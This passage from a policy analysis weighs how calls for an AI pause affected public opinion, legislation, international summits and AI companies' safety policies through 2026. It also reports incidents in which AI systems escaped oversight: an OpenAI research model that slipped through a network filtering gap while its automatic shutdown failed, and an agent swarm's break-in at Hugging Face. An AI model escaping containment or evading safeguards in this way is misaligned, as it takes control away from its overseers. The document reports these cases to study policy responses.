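These results apply poorly to calls for an AI pause, because most of the activists in the experiments used extreme tactics. Just Stop Oil blocked roads to make a fairly narrow demand, an end to new British oil and gas licences. AI campaigners have mostly made a far-reaching demand by ordinary means, such as letters, articles and marches. In February 2026, for example, PauseAI (2026) reported that just over 300 people had walked past AI companies' London offices to ask chief executives to back a pause. Simpson and colleagues' results suggest that such a demand does little to help moderates.

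The experiments also clearly distinguished the radical groups from the moderate ones, which nobody has done for AI. Both Sanders and the press did not clearly distinguish a pause from the pacing tools that the AI companies' employees had requested. Simpson and colleagues warn that a positive effect could shrink or reverse when the public sees two groups as one.

The direction of the effect may also depend on the audience's politics. For *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. In the short term, more coverage of the radical group Last Generation was associated with warmer comments about the moderate Fridays for Future on left-leaning news sites and colder ones on right-leaning sites. Neither pattern persisted over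 longer periods. American liberals and conservatives now differ in their concern about extinction from AI, so an average for the whole public could hide opposite effects in the two groups.

Support for a moderate group is also a poor measure of support for a policy. Radical tactics left support for climate policies unchanged in Simpson and colleagues' experiment and reduced it in the French one. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports that disruptive protests may worsen attitudes in the short term, but the damage seems to fade.

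### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether asking for an AI pause changes support for ordinary regulation. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a demand for a pause, a milder demand or a neutral article about AI, and then ask them all whether they support a measure such as compulsory safety audits. The 2023 letter would suit this experiment because it contains both kinds of demand. The milder version could omit the pause but keep the signatories, the warnings and the requests for auditing, liability and new regulators.

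The milder version is essential for interpreting the result. In these invented examples, 60% of people who read the neutral article support audits.

| Neutral article | Milder demand | Pause demand | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 64% | The pause makes audits look reasonable (a positive flank effect) |
| 60% | 64% | 64% | The warnings raise support, and the pause adds nothing |
| 60% | 64% | 60% | The pause cancels the gain from the milder demand |
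| 60% | 60% | 56% | The pause puts people off regulation in general |

Without the milder version, nobody could distinguish the top two rows. Asking people whether the pause demand changed their minds would not solve the problem. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of respondents said disruptive protests reduced their support for action on climate change, but in an experiment in the same survey, reminding people of the protests did not change their beliefs.

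The effects in earlier studies were often only 3 or 4 points, so the experiment would need many participants. The number required in each group is roughly

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the expected level of support and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If p is 0.6 and d is 0.04, n is about 2,350, or just over 7,000 people for three groups. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take four times as many.

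Support for regulation, like support for a pause, may already be too high to rise much. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely American voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative they saw. Researchers could instead ask people to choose between AI regulation and other uses of public money or lawmakers' time. They should also repeat the questions after two months and include a version in which opponents reply to the call for a pause, since the public rarely hears only one side.

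The result would also depend on when the experiment took place. In August 2026 the consultancy Engagious (2026) tested warnings about catastrophic AI risks in focus groups. After the full extent of the Hugging Face break-in emerged, it replaced references to Musk, Altman and Amodei in its script with an account of the incident. Participants who heard the new script found the warnings much more believable, and most had not heard of the break-in before. The groups were small and Engagious did not assign people to scripts at random, but the same demand could plausibly persuade more people after an accident than before one. By now, many participants would also have already heard a call for a pause, even in the neutral group, so the experiment would measure the effect of one more call rather than the first.

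## Hearings, laws and summits after the calls

Official responses are easier to trace than opinion because officials leave dated records. These responses range in importance from a press secretary's reply to a law that regulators enforce.

Each response below gets one of three grades for its link to a call. "Cited" means an official document names the call, though this does not prove that the call influenced the response. "Plausible" means the timing and content fit, but no known official document names the call. "Absent" means officials began the measure before the call or recorded other reasons for it.

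### The first weeks in Washington and Brussels

American officials said little about the 2023 letter at first. According to TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington*, Senator Gary Peters had led a hearing on AI's risks and opportunities earlier in March but had not responded to the letter days after its release. When a reporter asked about the letter at a daily White House briefing, press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles from 2022, already addressed a number of the letter's concerns.

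Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told TechTarget that many agencies were already acting on worries about AI and that governments needed to improve this work rather than start again. Peters's hearing supports his point because it took place before the letter, so some of the later hearings would probably have happened anyway.

The response in Brussels was warmer. On 17 April, 12 members of the European Parliament published an open letter. They mentioned the Future of Life Institute's letter and agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed political attention, though they found some of its statements alarmist. They asked President Biden and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to convene a global summit, but did not ask for a pause. They also promised to write rules for powerful general-purpose models into the European Union's AI law.

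This is the strongest cited link from 2023. The signatories included Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the AI law and could act on the promise themselves. But Euractiv, a news site that covers EU policy, had reported in mid-March that the two were already proposing duties for companies that make general-purpose models, so they could not have got that idea from the pause letter, which came out two weeks later. The pause letter may still have helped them to persuade colleagues before the committee vote on 11 May. Drafts and correspondence from those weeks could show whether it did.

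### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

The best-documented American response came seven weeks after the letter made the news, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus. The official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), includes the senators' stated reasons for holding it. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, played a clone of his voice reading an opening statement that ChatGPT had written, and said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said that nobody could have held the hearing a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". No senator or witness mentioned the letter in an opening statement. Montgomery came closest when she said that "we don't have to slam the brakes on innovation".

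The pause came up during the questioning, but few people supported it. Altman said that OpenAI had waited more than six months before releasing GPT-4 and had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months. Instead of a fixed-length pause, he preferred audits and safety standards that a model would have to pass. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Marcus, who had signed the letter, said that he supported its spirit and cared more about the release of models than about research. Senator Cory Booker predicted that companies would not pause because nobody could force them to, and Blumenthal warned that foreign rivals would not stop.

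The letter's milder requests drew more support. Blumenthal wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access and pay for the harm they cause. The signatories had asked for much of this too. The law firm Pillsbury noted that Senators Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker all supported a federal agency for AI. The letter had called for new regulators, but Altman also told the hearing that the government might consider licensing and testing models above a threshold of capability. Because Altman and the letter recommended similar measures, the record does not show how much influence each had.

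The organisers did gain access to the hearing. Blumenthal entered a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute, dated the day before, into the record, and Marcus testified. But written submissions are a poor measure of influence. The memorandum is about three pages long, while a report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the group that had asked the Federal Trade Commission to halt new GPT releases, runs to more than 1,200. The letter's link to the hearing's record is therefore documented, but its link to the decision to hold the hearing is only plausible.

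### Was Congress already moving?

Stanford University's yearly AI Index report counted one federal bill related to AI in 2015, 130 in 2021, 88 in 2022 and 181 in 2023. Each Congress lasts two years, and members introduce more bills in the first year than in the second, so 2021 is a fairer comparison for 2023 than 2022 is. The number of bills rose 39% from 2021 to 2023, though it doubled from 2022 to 2023. Bills had been multiplying long before the letter was published in March 2023, and ChatGPT came out shortly before the 2023 Congress began.

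Yearly totals are also too coarse to test the letter's effect, because the 2023 figure includes nearly three months before the letter. Congress publishes each bill's introduction date, so a researcher could count bills by week. The count would be more informative if it separated bills on measures the letter requested, such as audits and tracking of computing power, from bills on other AI topics.

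Hearings are harder to compare over time. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, describes a 25 July session as the Senate Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year and the second by Blumenthal's subcommittee. Without counts for earlier years, these five hearings cannot show whether the trend changed.

The July hearing is relevant to the suspicion that voluntary promises from companies would close the policy window. The White House had announced such promises days earlier, and Crowell & Moring reports that Blumenthal praised the administration for recognising the need to act. He still went ahead with the hearing, so the promises did not immediately end the Senate's interest. They may have mattered later. Congress had done little to rein in the industry by September 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial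 superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (ABC News, 2026).

### A law, an order and a summit

In its reviews of the letter, the institute listed the EU's AI law, President Biden's executive order and the British summit among the events that followed, and each has a different history.

The EU law sets duties for companies that make general-purpose models. If a company uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the company must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, but the governments of the member states agreed a text covering them in December 2022, before the letter. The letter therefore did not lead to the decision to regulate these models, though it may have affected how strict the rules became.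 Here too, ChatGPT is a strong rival explanation, because it gave lawmakers a famous example of a general-purpose system just as Parliament was settling its position.

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, share safety test results, and report large computing clusters. These requirements closely match the letter's request to track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. The order does not mention the letter, and other people were recommending similar measures by then, so the link is no more than plausible. Still, the resemblance is stronger evidence of a link than a shared general concern about AI would be, because few proposals in early 2023 asked governments to track computing power.

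Britain offers a better comparison, because its government set out its light-touch policy on the day the letter made the news. Ten weeks later, on 7 June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety. The letter may have helped change his priorities, as may the European lawmakers' request for a summit, his meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and the statement on extinction six days later. Events closer to the announcement better explain its timing, so the letter's contribution was probably indirect.

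The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but accepted no limits on its development. The hosts of later meetings replaced "safety" in the title with "action" (Paris, 2025) and "impact" (New Delhi, 2026).

### Bills for a moratorium in 2026

On 25 March 2026, three years after the 2023 letter was published, Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill's findings reproduce the letter's demand for a six-month pause, including the fallback that governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". The bill also quotes the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. A press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, uses the letter too.

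The link is therefore cited, but Sanders's bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, not the training of models. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws on a long list of matters, including federal approval of AI products before release, protection against job losses, no increase in consumers' electricity bills, and a right for local communities to refuse a data centre. It would end only when one of those laws expressly ended it. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws.

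Most of these conditions come from disputes over jobs, electricity and land, which the 2023 letter barely mentioned or left out. The letter is one of six items in a list of experts and executives who had asked for regulation or a slower pace. That list follows ten alarming remarks and plans attributed to people such as Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Sanders seems to have used the letter to support a proposal he would have made without it, though a drafting memo from his office that started with the letter would be evidence against this. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, and Congress has not passed it.

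Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the US government intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, because officials feared what the models could do in cyberattacks. The recorded reason has nothing to do with calls for a pause, so there is no link between the calls and the restrictions. The interventions also covered only access to finished models, so companies remained free to train new ones. They nevertheless show that even a government that publicly favours deregulation can slow a release within weeks when it sees a specific danger.

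#### The ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. They defined superintelligence more broadly than the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, whose introduction describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, systems that could easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

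The bill also bans AI systems with "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of them, such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six listed traits, the first of which is the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes the bill, and its main objection is based on the sponsors' own announcement that current models could already automate research and hack into computers. If so, the bill would ban models that companies already use, as well as future ones.

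On paper, this closes the loophole that the October 2025 statement left for companies' next models. It also makes the bill harder to pass. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that the bill covers reckless as well as intentional violations. ABC News reports that the bill is unlikely to pass, since Congress has struggled to agree on much smaller measures.

The bill is plausibly linked to the earlier calls, since its title and central prohibition resemble the 2025 statement, though the bill's ban is permanent. In its 3 September announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cited the Hugging Face break-in and the companies' own promises to stop, but neither of the institute's texts. Sanders had quoted both texts in the data-centre bill six months earlier, so the incident seems to have replaced the petitions as his main argument. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind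 also endorsed the bill, which suggests some support inside the companies for more than the pacing tools their colleagues had requested in July.

#### A narrower ban

In November, Casar focused on a narrower issue, AI that designs and builds better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to Reason, he posted "Ban RSI" a day after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. He then said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans.

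The timing suggests that METR's estimate prompted the post, but the idea was older. The July statement by AI company employees was about automated AI development. On 24 September, Anthony Aguirre asked countries to halt recursive self-improvement. Five days later, Representative Ro Khanna announced legislation to ban it temporarily, as reported in Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). Casar's own September bill already listed automated research first among the forbidden traits. Several callers and legislators had settled on the same target within about three months, so a link to the calls is plausible, but it can't be attributed to any single call.

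Definitions will matter if a skinny bill appears. According to Reason, the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. Every leading laboratory already uses AI in its research, so legislators would have to decide how much AI help would make research forbidden. They will also need to start again, because any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses.

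### Leaders at the United Nations

Calls to control AI reached heads of government in the week of 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, contains the full text of the leaders' declaration that led to talk of an international oversight body. On the day it was published, the declaration carried 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Others could still join, which may explain why some reports give 21 or 22 countries. The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, but did not ask anyone to stop development. They also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to explore a body that could set standards and convene countries when AI crossed a capability threshold.

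The leaders said they were acting because AI systems had recently evaded safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and because "leading scientists and executives" were warning that development might outpace control. The first reason clearly refers to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. The second fits Amodei's essay, the employees' statement and the older petitions equally well. The leaders named no particular call, so the link is only plausible. Industry leaders were also calling for independent testing by then, as Axios had found in separate proposals by Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis that summer.

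António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used his farewell address on 22 September to call for the "responsible pacing" of AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). The employees had used the word "pacing" in July, and its appearance in a UN speech eight weeks later suggests that their language had spread, either directly or through the press and Amodei. One word is weak evidence of a policy, but it helps to distinguish between the effects of the calls, because Guterres used the language of the people who asked for a slower pace, and Aguirre's account of the week mentions no leader who demanded a general moratorium.

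Aguirre, who had organised the 2023 letter, now asked for less than a general pause. He wanted licences for AI systems before development and release, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to only the most dangerous capabilities.

President Trump told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and promised to encourage the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, AI company executives asked the Security Council for more control of AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman wanted common testing standards and a fast system for reporting incidents, and that Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological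 weapons. Both men ran companies that the 2023 signatories had asked to pause, and had more access to the Security Council than most signatories ever had. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the letter and now co-chaired a UN scientific panel on AI, also spoke. His seat on the panel is better evidence that the UN accepted him than that the letter had influence, since he was already among the best-known scientists in the field when he signed.

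### What became binding

The table separates events that only produced words from measures that companies had to obey.

| Official response | Link to a call | Furthest point by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European lawmakers' open letter, April 2023 | Cited | Public statement |
| Senate hearing, May 2023 | Cited in submissions; plausible as a cause | Hearing, without a federal law |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Absent for the idea; plausible for the strictness | Law in force |
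| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Plausible | In force until Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Plausible, probably indirect | Non-binding declaration |
| Data-centre moratorium bill, March 2026 | Cited | Referred to committee |
| US limits on access to frontier models, summer 2026 | Absent | Government action |
| Superintelligence ban, September 2026 | Plausible | Introduced in Congress |
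| Bans on recursive self-improvement | Plausible | Announced |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | Plausible | Non-binding declaration |

The only actions with a cited link to the calls are statements, hearings and bills in committee. The measures that took effect have weaker links or none. This may be because legislators who expect to lose have more reason to quote famous allies, while officials who write binding rules refer to their legal powers and to specific risks. A researcher who searched only for citations would therefore find the most influence in the cases where policy changed least.

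Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. Companies reported to the government under it, but the Commerce Department had only proposed a permanent reporting rule when Trump revoked the order. The order therefore gets partial credit for output but none for lasting change.

The EU law has gone further. Its duties for new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission can fine the models' makers from August 2026. Under the time limits set out earlier, enforcement until March 2028 can count as an effect of the 2023 letter if someone shows that the letter made the rules stricter.

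ABC News reports that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order in September 2026 to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, while other possible presidential candidates were rushing out their own proposals. His order is closer to enforcement than anything in Congress, although federal efforts to override state AI laws could undo it. The order came shortly after both the summer's calls and the Hugging Face break-in, so a link to the calls is plausible, but the cause is uncertain.

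### Thirteen years for autonomous weapons

An earlier call for a moratorium shows how long an official response can take. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked governments to declare national moratoria on testing, producing and using "lethal autonomous robots", weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. He wanted the moratoria to last until countries agreed on an international framework. The major military powers did not stop, so the call failed by the definition used here.

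The issue still got onto the official agenda quickly. In November 2013, about six months after Heyns presented his report, the countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold a meeting of experts on it. The meetings continued for years without a decision to write rules. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a New York forum co-sponsored by Aguirre's institute asked governments to begin negotiating a binding treaty that November. On 21 November, governments agreed to start drafting rules (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, 2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

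The decision to draft came thirteen and a half years after the call. If international rules inspired by the 2023 letter took as long, drafting would begin in the autumn of 2036. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one country can hold up the rest, whereas a national legislature needs only a majority. The delay therefore shows how slow treaties can be, but it is a poor guide to how long laws such as the EU's take.

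The lag also makes Heyns's influence harder to judge. Human Rights Watch had asked for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in late 2012, and a coalition of campaign groups launched in April 2013, so the experts might have met without him. By 2026, governments had also watched armies in Ukraine use drones on a huge scale. Under a 36-month limit, his call would correctly count as having produced no policy gain, because nobody had begun to draft anything by 2016. Under a 14-year limit, it would count as a success, but Heyns would also get credit for a decision that the war may explain better.

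## What AI companies changed

A company that hears a call for a pause can change what it promises, what it does, or how fast its models improve. Its promises are published statements of what it will do, usually under some condition, and anyone with an archived copy can check them. Outsiders mostly learn what the company actually does from the company itself. A change in pace means its models improve more slowly than they would have without the call. Pace is the hardest to judge, because models can improve faster than they did last year and still more slowly than they otherwise would have.

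### Promises after the 2023 letter

Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but he set no condition for starting and announced no new schedule. He was correcting an early draft of the letter, which he said claimed that OpenAI was already training the model. A researcher would need an internal plan from before 29 March with an earlier start date to credit the signatories with a delay. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as stronger than GPT-4. During the proposed six-month pause, at least one company was therefore doing the work that the signatories wanted stopped.

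Company documents did change in autumn 2023. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic (2024) dates the first version of its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger, much like the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. It required Anthropic to have the next level's safeguards ready before its models reached that level, and to pause training if it fell behind until it caught up. The signatories had wanted an immediate pause of at least six months, whereas Anthropic would pause only if its own tests showed a danger that it could not yet handle.

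The policy came out in the same month that the letter's six months ended, but the timing alone proves little. Some advocates of such policies tied them to the pause debate. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with the nonprofit now called METR and is married to Anthropic's president, wrote in October 2023 that the world would pause if it were up to him, and that he considered policies of this kind a good compromise with people who disagreed. The pause debate therefore shaped how at least one advocate defended safety frameworks, but it may not have led Anthropic to write one. The company's founders had been working on safety for years before the letter, the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023, and before the Bletchley summit the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies.

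Anthropic's chief executive has since dismissed the early calls. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he complained that some people who warned about AI in 2023 and 2024 "called for extreme actions" without the evidence to justify them. He wrote both essays years later, so they are weaker evidence than a memo from 2023 would be, but they make it unlikely that the letter persuaded him.

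OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. Days later, at the Seoul summit, the follow-up to Bletchley, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define which risks it would consider intolerable. In the extreme case, it promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

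The Seoul commitments are the closest the industry has come to the 2023 letter's principle that developers should build powerful systems only when they are confident that the risks are manageable. But each company sets its own thresholds and faces no penalty for crossing them. The commitments' link to the letter is also remote. For example, if there is a 40% chance that the letter helped bring about the Bletchley summit and, given that, a 50% chance that the Seoul commitments depended on the summit, the chance that the letter contributed by this route is 20%.

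### A promise to pause, revised

Anthropic gave up its original promise in February 2026. In a TIME interview that Futurism quotes, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company felt "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". According to TIME, Anthropic promised in its revised policy to delay development only if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

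Anthropic's policy counts first as a gain and then as a loss under the time limits set out earlier for company conduct. Within 12 months of the letter, the company published a rule for when it would stop development. It weakened the rule after about 35 months, just inside the 36-month limit. Both changes count as effects of the letter only if it influenced the policy, which nobody has shown.

The signatories had anticipated Kaplan's reason for dropping the promise, since they wanted a pause that included "all key actors". His explanation supports Dan Hendrycks's prediction that companies would not stop voluntarily while their competitors continued.

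### OpenAI's halts in August and September 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a more visible effect. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It would also slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. This is the clearest case so far of a company acting on a written promise to slow down.

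On 18 August, OpenAI went further by pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

OpenAI gave the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra as its reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. A version on its forum also mentioned rapid progress in the company's own research. OpenAI did not cite a public call as a reason. Sanders wrote to Altman on 10 August, eight days before this announcement but three days after OpenAI first restricted work on Astra, so his letter cannot have caused that first restriction.

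OpenAI's use of the word "pacing" suggests a connection with the employees' July statement. However, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A researcher who treated the statement purely as outside pressure on OpenAI would partly be counting the company's own policy as a cause of its behaviour.

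eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was also preparing a new version of its framework while the largest run was on hold. Anthropic's revision is a reason to compare the old and new versions closely, since a company that finds a rule expensive can obey it, relax it or do one after the other.

The second halt followed another escape, described in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). On 20 September, an internal research model that OpenAI was training offline found a gap in the network's filtering and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before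 somebody stopped it by hand.

Within a week, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It said it would resume after checking its fixes and testing them against deliberate attacks, and that it would retrain the escaped model from the beginning. On 28 September, it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns about the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

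The September suspension fits the definition of a moratorium, but Sanders's call failed because he had asked three companies to pause and only one stopped some of its work, for as long as it chose. The suspension seems to have lasted only about a month, since a post OpenAI published on 23 October included a section on resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

### Why rival chief executives agreed

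Between the two halts, the heads of the largest AI companies publicly agreed that development should slow. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 12 September. An hour later, Musk, whose SpaceX now owns the AI company he founded in 2023, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work.

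These statements were endorsements, not promises to slow down, since Musk, Altman and Hassabis named no rate, date or condition. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, but Berkowitz notes that he had stayed out of the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown. Altman made the most specific commitment of the three, promising outside oversight.

Amodei gave two reasons for his appeal. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he feared that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage if it behaved like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Other causes could explain why he published that week and why his rivals agreed within hours.

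Staff pressure is one possible explanation. Jacob Coxon had announced his departure from Anthropic on the Tuesday before the essay. AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* quotes his accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". He was not an isolated critic, since more than a thousand employees had already signed the July statement. Pressure from one former employee cannot explain the reactions of Musk and Hassabis, but the alarm he caused in Congress might.

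Berkowitz suggests another explanation, that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose, and he gives Sanders's plan to force a pause as the more extreme alternative. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, had already described lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August. If Berkowitz is right, Sanders's rejected demand worked as a threat that made a milder slowdown attractive to people it had not persuaded. That would be a positive radical flank effect on companies, which the experiments on public opinion could not detect. But Berkowitz infers this from timing, and a message in which an executive discussed the Sanders bill before endorsing Amodei would be much better evidence.

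Competition may also explain the endorsements. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and argued against letting the industry regulate itself. A leading company may favor a slower race to protect its lead, while companies behind may favor one to gain time to catch up. Since competition could explain an endorsement from any company, the endorsements are weak evidence for or against this explanation.

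David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, proposed a better test on the evening of 12 September. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Both companies did something that counts under this test. OpenAI suspended training within two weeks, and Anthropic announced a delay in November. But OpenAI's suspension followed an escape and might have happened even if nobody had endorsed anything.

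### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei called for embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who would have ongoing access to a company, similar to the access its employees have. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both its finished models and how it trained them. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

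Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given such access to six people from METR. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

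Anthropic lists earlier outside testing by METR and by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Those groups tested models at particular moments, whereas embedded evaluators watch a company's work over time. The 2023 signatories had wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and safety rules that independent experts would audit, so embedded evaluators resemble part of their request. Amodei did not credit them with the idea. He presented evaluators as the way to check any promise about pacing, and the summer's incidents were reason enough to want such checks.

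The practice has already shown some value. METR concluded in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research, which it could hardly have done without seeing internal data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see, though that is still better than trusting the company alone.

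### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next frontier model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from model capabilities to alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and related projects.

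Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei said the delay was not a response to any specific incident. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he wanted Anthropic to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety". In September, he had urged every frontier company to act as though the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. Those incidents could still have influenced the delay by changing Anthropic's standards, even if none of them triggered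 the decision two months later.

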